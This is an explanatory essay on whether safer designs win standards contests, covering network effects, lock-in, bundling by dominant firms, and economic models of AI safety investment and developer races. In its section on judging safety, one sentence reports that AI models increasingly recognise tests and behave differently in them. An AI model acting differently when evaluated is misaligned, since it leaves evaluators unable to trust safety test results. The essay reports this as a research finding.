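# Whether safer designs win when standards compete and dominant firms integrate, and what this predicts for AI

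## Competing standards, dominant firms and what "safer" means

A standards contest is a rivalry between incompatible designs that do the same job, and it often ends with nearly everyone using one of them. VHS and Betamax video cassettes went through such a contest, as did alternating and direct current. Protocols now compete to connect AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by operating other software) to tools and data, with the Model Context Protocol in the lead. Economists have mostly asked whether the better product wins these contests, and have much less often studied the narrower question of whether the safer one does. A design is technically safer than its rival if it does the same job with less expected harm. Expected harm is the chance of each possible accident multiplied by the damage it would do, added up over all possible accidents.

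The safer design may not win by default. Buyers often choose what other buyers have chosen. Many cannot tell which of two designs is safer, and they have little reason to find out when an accident would mostly hurt somebody else. But competition does not necessarily drive safety out. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model and the firms that build products on it. In its model, competition among those firms generally leads to more investment in safety. A dominant firm, with most of the market, can sometimes decide alone whether the safer design wins.

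### Why buyers follow other buyers

A standard is either a shared specification that lets products work together, such as the size of a light-bulb socket, or a shared rule for how safe products must be, such as how long a wall must resist fire. *Navigating the Complex World of Standards and Using Them Effectively*, part of the World Bank's World Development Report for 2025, adds that a standard must be written down and recognised by others, which excludes rules of thumb. One company's private format can count, as Microsoft's Word file format does.

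A network effect is the gain each user gets from other people using the same or a compatible product. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, distinguishes direct effects from indirect ones. Direct effects come from the other users themselves, as when a telephone becomes more useful because more people have one. Indirect effects come through complements, the things people use along with the product, as when a disc player becomes more valuable because studios release more films for it. Katz and Shapiro (1994) write in *Systems Competition and Network Effects* that popular products are inherently more valuable in markets like these.

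A design's installed base is the users and equipment already committed to it. A household's shelf of games for one console is a small part of that console's installed base. A switching cost is whatever a user must spend again to change, such as the trouble of closing one bank account and opening another. Tipping is the point after which new users join one design mainly because others have. The market for high-definition film discs tipped when one studio after another dropped the HD-DVD format, which left the HD-DVD player virtually worthless, according to Chicago Booth's *Tipping the Balance*.

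Lock-in occurs when people keep using a design because switching costs too much or requires others to switch too, even if another design would serve them better. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, though it is disputed. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that the later Dvorak layout was much better, and Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis contested the evidence in 1990. Klemperer thinks the market never provided a good test, because somebody might well have invented a better keyboard later, and nothing could have persuaded the first generations of typists to wait for it.

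A gateway is a converter that lets users of one design work with another, like a travel adaptor for a foreign socket. Gateways reduce lock-in, but they can introduce faults of their own. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) gives the example of device drivers, the software that translates between an operating system and a printer or keyboard. Drivers are commonly believed to cause more system failures than anything else.

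This can happen even when buyers act sensibly. Klemperer notes that each buyer may expect the others to pick a low-quality product simply because its maker succeeded in the past, which makes it sensible to pick it too. Early adopters' preferences also count for more than later ones. This is a particular problem for safety because a new design's accident record builds up only with use, and the market may already have tipped toward one design by the time that record is informative.

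### Compatibility standards and safety standards

Compatibility standards determine which products work together, while safety standards set how safe a product must be. The World Bank classifies safety standards as quality standards, along with those for performance and reliability. By Farrell and Simcoe's count, compatibility standards made up about 43% of the 2006 American national catalogue of standards, and performance measurement and safety standards made up much of the rest.

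Compatibility standards and safety standards spread for different reasons. A manufacturer can't sell light bulbs that don't fit the socket, so manufacturers mostly follow compatibility standards without being forced to. But they may still sell plenty of bulbs that are slightly more likely to start a fire. This is consistent with the World Bank's finding that standards meant to reduce harm to other people are mostly mandatory, even though most standards are voluntary.

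A single standard can cover both compatibility and safety. BS 1363, the British standard for household plugs and sockets, sets dimensions so that any maker's plug fits any maker's socket, and it also sets safety and testing requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, the law requires every appliance in the UK to come with such a plug. A note in the part on sockets, BSI's *13 A plugs, socket-outlets, adaptors and connection units*, links certain clauses to "safety and interchangeability".

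Wiring Matters' *The Origin of the BS 1363 Plug and Socket-Outlet System* (2006) traces the standard's safety features to a committee of electrical engineers that met 22 times between 1942 and 1944. The committee wanted shutters over the socket holes to protect children. It also wanted many more sockets per house without the expense of a separate circuit for each, so it proposed a ring of cable serving all of them from one large fuse. Because a fuse that large may not protect a lamp's thin cord, each plug got its own small fuse.

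The fused plug was thus part of a cheaper system, which according to a 1957 government pamphlet saved about a quarter of the cost of wiring a house. The design gave up little or nothing in price, speed or ability to be safer. The war had stopped new building and a huge building programme was coming, so the old sockets mattered less than an installed base normally would. The committee also thought a single standard valuable enough to override "comparatively minor technical consideration". Safer designs will not often meet conditions this favourable.

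### What a dominant firm can do

An incumbent is a firm that already holds a large share of a market or controls a widely used platform. It integrates when it builds a function, or a neighbouring stage of production, into its own product. When someone else has developed a safer version of that function, the incumbent has roughly three options.

A dominant firm can adopt the safer design. Farrell and Simcoe describe an argument that it often should want to, because whoever controls a platform earns more when the things people use with it are good, and so has an incentive to arrange their supply efficiently. Adoption by a dominant firm is also fast, since one decision reaches a large part of the market and no committee has to agree. But Farrell and Simcoe note that the incentive weakens if the firm has a large installed base, or if independent suppliers would strengthen a competing platform.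 The argument also covers only what the platform's customers will pay for, so it leaves out harm to anyone else.

A dominant firm can bundle its own less safe version. Sony put a Blu-ray player into its PlayStation console to promote that format against HD-DVD. Farrell and Simcoe cite one reading in which Microsoft used the cycle of Windows upgrades to overtake the Netscape browser. Buyers got the disc player or the browser along with something they wanted anyway, so they had less reason to compare it with the alternative. Neither contest was about safety, but bundling would work just as well for an unsafe component as for a safe one. Klemperer adds that a dominant firm may never need to make a better product if everyone believes it could always win the market back with one.

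A dominant firm can also buy the supplier of the safer part or shut that supplier out. If it buys the supplier, it may fit the part to everything it sells, withhold the part from rivals, or drop it. To shut the supplier out, it only needs to control how other products connect to its own. When Atari built a converter so that its customers could play Nintendo's games, Nintendo blocked it by asserting intellectual property in an encryption chip inside each new game. A platform owner could do the same to a company that sells a safety component for its platform.

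### How safety differs from ordinary quality

People find out within a week whether a keyboard is comfortable, but they may use a dangerous heater for years without learning that it is dangerous. When buyers cannot tell good products from bad, they will pay only for average quality. Sellers whose good products cost more to make then leave the market, so average quality falls and the price falls with it. Economists call this spiral the market for lemons.

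*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how buyers respond when AI systems vary in quality, using 330 participants. Each participant made 30 judgements, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and could hand any of them to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. With no information about the systems, people used them too little when few were bad and too much when most were. They learned only a little over the rounds, although they saw after every choice whether the answer was right. The pool of systems changed each round, so nobody could stay with a good one they had found. A label showing test accuracy improved choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, even though one in three bad systems also passed the test.

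That experiment measured accuracy and data quality, so it bears only indirectly on safety. Safety seems harder to judge, because most uses of an unsafe product end without an accident and give the user no warning. Experts also have trouble judging the safety of AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a failure to find risks in an AI system does not show that the risks are low, and that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them.

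Safety also differs in who is harmed when it is missing. External harm falls on people other than the buyer and the seller, and a buyer who cares only about price and performance will not pay to prevent it. The World Bank notes that in the nineteenth century, the demand for boiler standards came from the workers most likely to die in boiler explosions. Where harm falls on others, private firms may have no strong commercial reason to write a safety standard, and governments or other public bodies often have to lead.

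The protection a buyer gets may also depend on what other people use. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this with two airlines that transfer bags to each other. An airline that does not screen its own bags has a 10% chance (p) of losing 1,000 (L) to a bomb in one of them. If the other airline does not screen, there is also a 20% chance (q) of the same loss from a transferred bag. Screening costs 95 (c) and removes only the risk from the airline's own bags.

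If the other airline screens, screening saves pL, or 100, which exceeds its cost of 95. If the other does not, screening saves only pL(1 − q), or 80, because in a fifth of cases a transferred bag would cause the loss anyway. So either both airlines screen or neither does. Each bears an expected cost of 95 if both screen and 280 if neither does. They can get stuck at 280 because neither gains by being the first to screen. A transferred bag did cause such a loss in 1988, when a bomb in a bag first checked in on another airline destroyed Pan Am flight 103.

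Kunreuther and Heal point out that investment in protection can work like a network effect. Once enough firms invest, the rest will want to follow, so an industry can tip toward safety. But that shift may never start, even when every firm would be better off if all of them invested.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models can give the conditions under which firms invest in safety, but they can't establish which conditions hold in a real industry. In the airline example, each firm screens whatever the other does if screening costs less than 80, and neither screens if it costs more than 100. Between those figures, either outcome can last. These limits are exact for identical airlines with screening that never fails. If the airlines' costs differ enough, one may screen while the other does not.

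Erlei and colleagues could isolate causes by changing the number of bad systems, or the information on the label, while holding everything else constant, which is impossible in a real market. To do this, they fixed the price and left out sellers. Participants earned ten pence for a correct answer, and people may choose differently when they risk injury. Sellers who could hide a defect might also do so.

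Researchers can estimate the size of an effect from market data, but they usually need a model to do it. *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects* measures tipping by comparing a market's expected concentration with what it would have been without indirect network effects, which nobody can observe. The ideal data would come from settings where chance gave one design an early lead and the designs clearly differed in quality. Farrell and Simcoe say such natural experiments are hard to find. Studying safety would also require accident counts for each design, and these are small where accidents are rare.

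Histories show who blocked whom and how, but they rarely settle motives. Farrell and Simcoe cite two studies of how the chipmaker Intel handled USB, the standard computer connector. One stresses that Intel gave up control of the technology, and the other argues that it manipulated a later version to get ahead of competitors. Writers also choose histories because they are memorable. *The Economics and Strategy of Standardization* lists prominent contests over minicomputers, word processors, modems and video recorders, none of which was decided by safety. Contests may also be a poor sample of how standards come about. Farrell and Simcoe report a count of some 250 compatibility standards in a typical laptop, of which single companies produced about 20% and industry consortia and formal standards bodies produced the rest.

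## Economic models of when a better design loses

Suppose two designs do the same job. Each user gets 10 units of benefit from design F, or 12 from the safer design S, plus 0.1 units for every other person using the same design. If 80 people use F and 20 use S, a newcomer would get 18 units from F (10 plus 8) but only 14 from S (12 plus 2), so the newcomer picks F. That widens F's lead and gives the next newcomer more reason to pick it. Yet everyone would be 2 units better off if they all used S than if they all used F.

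S attracts newcomers only if it already has more than 40 of the 100 users. The threshold is higher if some of S's benefit goes to people other than the buyer. If one of S's two extra units of value is reduced harm to bystanders, which self-interested buyers ignore, newcomers value S at 11 instead of 12, and it needs more than 45 users.

| Users on F and S | Newcomer's gain from F | Newcomer's gain from S | Gain from S if one unit goes to outsiders |
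|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| 60 and 40 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| 55 and 45 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 15.5 |
| 40 and 60 | 14 | 18 | 17 |

With N users, a gain of n per fellow user and a quality advantage of q, the better design needs more than N/2 − q/(2n) users to attract newcomers. The stronger the network effect, the closer this threshold is to half the market. If the gain per fellow user were below 0.02 in this example, S would attract newcomers even if nobody used it.

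### How chance can pick the winner

F may have got its 80 users by luck. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled a market where neither of two designs starts ahead. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order. Half naturally prefer one design and half the other. Each buyer's old equipment has just worn out, so the buyer cannot wait. The buyer values each design by its natural appeal plus a gain for each earlier adopter of that design, then picks the one with the higher total and keeps it for good.

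At first, buyers follow their own tastes, and the lead rises or falls by one with each purchase, as if by coin toss. Eventually one design gets so far ahead that even buyers who would otherwise prefer the other one choose it, and from then on everyone picks the leader. Mathematicians call this a random walk with absorbing barriers.

To win over buyers who prefer the other design, a design needs a lead in adopters equal to the strength of their preference divided by the gain per earlier adopter. Suppose careful buyers prefer S by 3 units, other buyers prefer F by 2, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1. Then F must get 30 adopters ahead to win over the careful buyers, while S must get only 20 ahead to win over the rest. F therefore has a 20/(20 + 30), or 40%, chance of taking the whole market, even though its total benefit is lower. If one of the 3 units went to outsiders and careful buyers ignored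 it, F's chance would be 50%.

This result holds only if the benefit keeps growing with each adopter. In Arthur's model, the two designs end up with equal shares if designs instead get less attractive as more people use them, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out. Both can also survive if the gains from adoption level off.

A small subsidy can shift the odds toward the better design early on. After lock-in, it does nothing unless it is large enough to offset the rival design's whole advantage, which keeps growing. This is a problem for safety because the subsidy is cheapest before accident records exist to justify it.

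Arthur recalls in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals rejected his paper on lock-in over six years. It was published in 1989 and became one of the best-known papers on the subject. The model's simplicity limits it, because it assumes that buyers look only at past adopters and that nobody owns either design or sets a price for it.

### What buyers expect other buyers to do

Buyers may care more about how many people will use a design than about how many use it now. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled firms that sell equally good products. Buyers first predict the size of each firm's network. The firms then decide how much to sell, and buyers compare prices. Buyers' expectations must come true in the model, but several outcomes can meet this condition with the same costs and tastes. If everyone expects one firm to dominate,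 they will pay more for its product, which makes it dominant.

One can work out from their equations when expectations alone can shut a firm out. Suppose two firms sell incompatible products, and let A be the most that anyone would pay for either product if nobody else used it, minus the cost of production. One firm can be stuck with no sales purely because nobody expects it to have any, but only if the other firm's network is worth at least A to each user. If the excluded firm's product were worth q more to every buyer, the network would have to be worth at least A + 2q. A safer product is therefore harder to shut out, but only to the extent that buyers value its safety.

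The firms also choose whether to make their products compatible. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to resist compatibility even when it would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to want it, sometimes even when it would leave society worse off. A new, safer design usually starts with few users, so its maker will often want compatibility when the incumbent does not.

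In some models, incumbents accept compatibility. Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009) let firms adjust their prices as their installed bases change. If network effects are not too strong, firms that start with similar installed bases choose compatibility. If one of them pulls ahead, the smaller one cuts its prices to catch up, which restores both firms' interest in staying compatible. A new design competing with an established one starts with a smaller installed base, so it does not meet the condition for this result.

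### When a group switches and when it gets stuck

An industry can sometimes leave an inferior standard without outside help. Suppose ten firms all want to move to a safer standard as long as the others do, and they decide in turn. The tenth firm will move if the other nine have. The ninth knows this, so it will move if the first eight have. The same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, so the first firm moves, knowing the rest will follow. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that firms with identical preferences and complete information cannot get trapped in an inferior standard.

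Firms can get trapped in an old standard if they are unsure what the others want. Each may wait for another to switch first, even though all of them would have followed. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. Talking to each other solves the problem if the firms agree, but it can make inertia worse if they don't. Firms may also be less willing to talk about safety than about other improvements, because asking for a safer standard may look like admitting that their current product is dangerous.

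Farrell and Saloner's 1986 model adds an installed base of users already committed to the old design, while new users arrive gradually. The first people to choose the new design suffer most from incompatibility because few others use it yet. If they won't go first, the new design never catches on, however much later users would have gained. New users can also make the opposite mistake, which Farrell and Saloner called excess momentum, by rushing to the new design without considering the loss to people left with the old one. Those people could become less safe if nobody maintains the old equipment, even when the new design is safer.

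In the same model, a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently, and the timing of a product announcement can determine whether people adopt the product. An early announcement gives buyers a reason to wait. Farrell and Simcoe cite evidence that the announcement of DIVX, a rival disc format, temporarily slowed the adoption of DVDs. A company developing a safer product could use the same tactic to stop the market tipping, but so could a company whose promised product is no safer or never arrives.

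### When nobody knows which design is safer

In the models so far, buyers know how good each design is for them. Robin Cowan, an economist who also studied lock-in in nuclear reactors, dropped this assumption in a 1991 model. Liebowitz and Margolis explain in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that each use of a technology in Cowan's model gives users experience, which makes the technology work better, and also makes them more certain of how good it is. If the better design has bad early results, it may never get enough further use to improve or to show its worth, so people can settle on the worse one.

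Because accidents are rare, a public authority can easily misjudge which design is safer. Suppose S causes an accident in 1% of installations and F in 2%, and the authority tries each design ten times. There is about an 8% chance that S has at least one accident while F has none. If the authority then drops S, it learns nothing more about S's safety. Continued use of F will eventually reveal its 2% accident rate, but that still looks better than one accident in ten. Overrating a design is easier to correct, because the authority keeps using it and sees the accidents.

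About 74% of the time, neither design has any accidents in its first ten trials. The authority must then choose on another basis, such as price or popularity. It could run more trials, but a private buyer would take a risk with each one, and much of the knowledge would go to later buyers. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that a planner who counted the benefit to later buyers might avoid the kind of lock-in Cowan describes.

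### The case against avoidable lock-in

Liebowitz and Margolis agree that early choices can have lasting effects, which economists call path dependence, but argue that this is usually not a market failure. They distinguish three degrees of it. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists but does no harm, for instance because the alternatives were equally good. In second-degree path dependence, people come to regret a choice but could not have known better when they made it. Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable mistake, where someone knew of a better option and there was a feasible way to get it.

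The distinction matters for safety because many hazards are discovered late. If builders use a material that everyone thinks is harmless, and it proves toxic thirty years later, their choice was second-degree. Installing more of it after the discovery could be third-degree, but only if the alternative is worth its cost.

Liebowitz and Margolis count lock-in as a market failure only if it is remediable, meaning that someone can show a feasible change whose benefits exceed all its costs, including the cost of organising it. Suppose all 100 people in the opening example use F, and switching to S costs each of them 3 units. Each would gain only 2 units from S, so they are right to stay with F.

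If a change is worth making, someone can profit from bringing it about. Liebowitz and Margolis compare the owner of a technology to a landowner who offers cheap leases to the first firms on a site and charges more once other firms want to be near them. Patents and copyrights let the owner of a design set prices in the same way.

In the opening example, with 80 users on F and 20 on S, the owner of S would have to pay the next newcomer 4 units to join. Each person who joins makes S more attractive by 0.1, so the payments shrink to zero after 40 newcomers, for a total of 82 units. The owner can then start charging and recover the money from about 40 more newcomers. This assumes that F's existing users don't switch and that F's owner doesn't pay newcomers too. If both owners can pay, Liebowitz and Margolis expect the design that creates more wealth to have the advantage, because its owner has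 more to gain.

Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical example is the contest between Betamax and VHS. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before VHS arrived in the summer of 1977, but VHS was outselling it within months, and by more than two to one by mid-1979. They attribute this to VHS's larger cassette, which held more tape and so could record for longer. Betamax's early lead didn't lock buyers in, but longer recording is a visible benefit that goes to the buyer. The first American advertisements for VHS promised four hours for $1,000, and makers of safer machines will rarely have such a simple number to advertise.

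The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard is also about whether a market sustained a remediable error. Paul David repeated a claim that typists who switch to the Dvorak layout recover the cost of retraining within ten days, which would make sticking with QWERTY such an error. Liebowitz and Margolis found no convincing case of one, in keyboards or in any other market.

### Benefits that nobody can charge for

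The owner of a safer design can charge its users, but can't easily charge bystanders for the accidents the design prevents. This weakens Liebowitz and Margolis's argument. In the example, if one of S's two extra units goes to bystanders, the owner must pay the next newcomer 5 units instead of 4. The payments end after 50 newcomers and total 127.5 units instead of 82. The owner could still recover this, but would need more time and capital.

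The problem is worse if users have to give something up for the safety of others. Suppose S gives its users 9 units and outsiders 3. Its total benefit is still 12, compared with 10 for F, but users now prefer F even before counting its larger network. F's owner can therefore afford to pay newcomers more than S's owner can, so competition between owners now favours the design that is worse for society.

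Better coordination does not solve this either. Imagine again that all 100 people use F, but that switching to S costs each of them only 1.5 units. If each user gets both of S's extra units, each gains 0.5 by switching, and they might agree to switch at a single meeting. If one of those units goes to outsiders, each user loses 0.5 by switching. They could then vote unanimously to stay with F, even though switching would still leave society better off.

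Many standards have no owner, so nobody can recover the cost of paying the first users. Similarly, Farrell and Simcoe note that firms in standards bodies have little reason to invest in improvements their competitors can use for free. Some firms still give a design away because they expect to profit elsewhere, as Xerox's researchers did with the Ethernet networking protocol. Arthur suggests giving early adopters a right to compensation from later ones, but notes that a narrow right would be easy to get around, while one that covered a whole technology would discourage other people from exploring it.

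The demand for a remedy still applies when harm is external. A gain to bystanders from a safer design does not by itself justify a safety rule, because the rule has costs, including enforcement, and a regulator can choose the wrong design. An owner's payments or an agreement among users can fix a coordination problem, but external harm usually calls for a measure that makes buyers or sellers take account of it, such as a tax, legal liability or a mandatory standard.

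### Four routes to compatibility

Farrell and Simcoe describe four ways an industry can make its products compatible: a contest in the market, a standards committee, a decision by a dominant player, or a gateway. They warn that little systematic evidence exists on how the four compare. The models do suggest how each would affect a safer design.

In a market contest, a safer design faces all the obstacles above. The contest can be quick, although buyers may wait for fear of backing the loser. Farrell and Simcoe cite work by Luís Cabral and Tobias Kretschmer suggesting that a government may do best to prolong a contest if tipping towards the wrong technology would cause large losses, because that gives people time to learn. This argument seems to suit safety particularly well, since accident records build up slowly. But a longer contest also delays a common standard and leaves more users with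 equipment for the losing design.

A standards committee can consider a design that has hardly any users. Its members compare the options directly, often in an engineering culture that values technical quality. Farrell and Simcoe therefore see some reason to expect better standards from committees than from market contests. Most accredited bodies require a supermajority and a formal answer to objections made in good faith. In a 1988 model by Farrell and Saloner, committees reach agreement more often than markets do, but more slowly. The delay hurts a safer design if people keep buying an older one in the meantime.

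Committees also have limits as judges of safety. They usually can't force anyone to adopt their standards, and the firms that attend may have little reason to represent bystanders. Firms can also choose which committee to approach. In a model by Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole that Farrell and Simcoe discuss, a technology's sponsor picks the friendliest committee whose approval would still persuade users to adopt it. If sponsors sought safety approval this way, the approved designs would be only as safe as users demanded.

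If a dominant firm imposes a safer design, the design doesn't have to win users one by one. The firm may be willing to pay much of the cost, but it may also misjudge which design is safer. A government can also impose a standard, and it can take outsiders into account. But Farrell and Simcoe warn that governments may lack expertise, fall under the influence of the industry they regulate, or lock everyone into a poor choice.

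These routes can work better in combination. Farrell and Simcoe modelled a committee in which a neutral but poorly informed outsider can impose a standard if the members are deadlocked. This often works better than letting the outsider choose immediately, and often better than leaving the committee to argue until someone gives in. A safety regulator could take this role, letting engineers bring out the differences between designs first and stepping in before the old design gained too many more users.

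A gateway lets a safer design compete with fewer users. When 80 people use F and 20 use S, a one-way gateway that gives users of S half the value of F's network adds 4 units to S. A newcomer then gets 18 units from either design. If one of S's extra units benefits outsiders rather than users, the gateway has to provide five-eighths of the value of F's network for the two designs to be equally attractive. No single group has to bear the whole burden of switching, and the people who benefit from the gateway typically pay to develop it.

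The maker of F may try to stop this. Farrell and Simcoe note that a firm can degrade a connection without blocking it. For example, a document opened in a rival's word processor may have a scrambled layout. Even a gateway that works well can make S less safe while helping it spread, because it may expose users of S to failures in F. If those failures lowered the value of S to each user by one unit in the example, S would be worth 17 to a newcomer, and F would win again.

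## Economic models of how much safety firms build in

The models of standards contests take each design's safety as given, but firms choose how safe to make their designs. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson argued that software companies often have good commercial reasons to build in too little safety.

### Shipping first and securing later

Software markets tend to end up with one dominant firm because software is expensive to write but cheap to copy, and because of network effects and switching costs. Firms therefore rush to enter, which is why Anderson considers the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many such markets.

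In the earlier example, the safer design S stops attracting newcomers once it is 20 users behind F. If the extra safety work delays S's launch until F has 30 users, S loses the market.

A platform also needs developers to write applications for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson uses this to explain why Microsoft shipped Windows 95 and 98 with little security. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with privileges that made the controls irrelevant. Users had little reason to demand better security when the harm fell on others. Anderson cites economist Hal Varian's remark that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers, but not even $1 to stop attackers using those computers against somebody else.

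Anderson's best evidence is a comparison of cash-machine fraud across countries. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud, while American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security. This comparison uses actual losses and supports the claim that liability matters, though the countries may have differed in other ways. For the claim about shipping early, Anderson offers examples but no comparison with firms that waited.

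### Safety spending in the AI supply chain

Most of what AI companies do to manage risk is voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). How much safety they build in therefore depends heavily on what they gain from it. There is little direct evidence on this. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. None of the economic models of AI below uses data on what companies spend on safety, so they can only show what follows from their assumptions.

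*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy, models an AI provider and the competing firms that are its customers. For example, these could be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the provider over a fee, adds its own safety training and decides how much to sell.

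A firm's cost per sale is a + b/n^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and n is the amount of safety training data. The second term is the safety cost, which is the penalty for imperfect training. Its scale is set by b, and β sets how quickly more data reduces it. If b is 8 and β is 0.5, the safety cost is 8/√16, or 2, with 16 units of data, 1 with 64 units, and 0.5 with 256. Each halving takes four times as much data, so at some point more data costs a firm more than it saves.

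Competition raises this stopping point above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with lower accident costs can take customers from its rivals, which is a gain for that firm but not for the industry. Suppose there are m firms, and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Tsoy's equations imply that a cut in a firm's own costs is worth (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much to the firm as to the industry. With four firms and γ at 0.8, it is worth three times as much. If β is 0.5, each firm aims for about 2.1 times as much safety data as would maximise the industry's total profit.

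However, adding competitors doesn't always make products safer. Each new firm cuts into the others' sales and profits, so each finds it worthwhile to acquire less safety data. Tsoy's main benchmarks also leave out the harm accidents do to consumers, so firms that spend more than the industry would like may still spend too little.

The provider may underinvest in safety. In the main version of the model, it pays nothing for accidents and gains from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer AI model. Bargaining gives it only part of what the firms save. Its data is also less relevant to each firm's work, so 100 units of it might count as only ten of the firm's own. If data transfers at that rate, and the provider charges a subscription fee and receives half of the savings, it collects a quarter of the data that would be best for it and its customers together. The firms can make up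 the difference, but each must then collect data that the provider could have collected once for all of them.

Tsoy also finds that moving existing liability from the firms to the provider would change only the fees, because the provider would pass the cost on through them. Cash-machine customers could not renegotiate terms with their banks, which may be why it mattered so much who bore the burden of proof.

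The model covers errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. It also assumes that more safety data never makes an AI system less useful, so firms never have to choose between a safer product and a more capable one.

### When a weak safety rule backfires

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level for the firms' products never reduces total investment in safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a minimum can reduce it. In their simplest model, a developer raises an AI system to some level of safety, and a specialist who adapts it for a particular use can raise it further. If each one's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and they equally split revenue equal to the final safety level, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5.

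Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49. The developer can then contribute no safety itself, because the specialist must make up the whole amount. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005, and safety drops from 0.5 to 0.49. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the minimum itself, a loss of up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both sides a share, some minimum lowers safety in this way.

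Regulating both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would have preferred this outcome even without the rules, but neither could trust the other to do its part.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the way Laufer and colleagues model costs, competition and bargaining. The treatment of costs seems to matter most. In Laufer and colleagues' model, each further improvement costs the specialist more than the last, so without a rule the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done. Anything the developer leaves out is therefore missing from the final product. Tsoy's firms buy data at a constant price, topping it up to the level they want, so a minimum makes them do more only if it is above that level.

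The timing of payment also affects how much a developer gains from investing in safety. In Laufer and colleagues' paper, the companies agree on how to share revenue before they invest, so the developer earns nothing extra for saving the specialist the cost of complying. In Tsoy's paper, the provider invests first and can then charge more for a safer model. If real providers can't charge more for safer models, regulators have a reason to set rules for providers as well as for the firms that use their models.

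### Races between AI developers

Neither supply-chain model includes a race to develop the most powerful AI first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; later published in *AI and Society*) models several teams that can each improve their chance of finishing first by skimping on safety. In this model, more teams, more enmity between them and more information about rivals can each increase the danger. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes this as a static race, in which teams cannot watch each other and respond.

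*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change the speed of their AI development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction, g, of the firms' top speed. A disaster could end both firms' profits, but only once the more advanced firm's AI goes beyond what this knowledge can handle.

Each firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by β for each unit of its rival's. A firm that slows down alone, from a top speed of 1 to g, loses (1 − g)α in profit growth. If both firms slow to g, each loses (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slowdown makes up for part of the loss. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, a firm loses 1 if it slows alone and 0.5 if both slow.

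The outcome depends on how these losses compare with the rate of disaster that racing would bring. If that rate is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, they may both race or both keep to the safe pace, just as the two airlines could both screen bags or both not. Above 1, they can't both keep racing, because a firm in the lead would do better to slow down even if its rival didn't. If safety research were faster, with g at 0.9, the thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms would slow down at much lower levels of risk.

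Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that keeps new models internal for a while can build a lead before the other notices. In the middle range, firms then keep to the safe pace only if the delay before release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, so society could be better off with a safe pace at levels of risk where these firms would still race.

Gan (2026) splits the incentive to race into parts in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this transition takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power each lab puts into research would lengthen the transition to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

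Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, the hazard must fall by 0.25%, because labs prefer to have their profits sooner. A racing lab requires another 0.50% because it counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, and a further 7.5% because arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. The total is about 8.3%, or 33 times the reduction required under the common rule.

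The 7.5% rests on Gan's assumption that racing labs put half their computing power into research, not on a measurement. Gan set the strength of the contest to match that assumption. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The contest's share of the difference in catastrophe risk also depends on which cause Gan removes first and on how dangerous racing is to begin with.

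| Contest's share of the difference in risk | If racing carries a 75% risk | If racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Removing the uncounted danger first | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger needs only a third as much gain to justify going faster as a lab that counts all of it.

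If all three labs raised the share of computing power they use for safety from 5% to 25%, they would also race faster, and the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%. If they did the same safety work under a common rule, the risk would be about 4%. If only one lab slowed to the pace of the common rule, the risk would fall to 57%.

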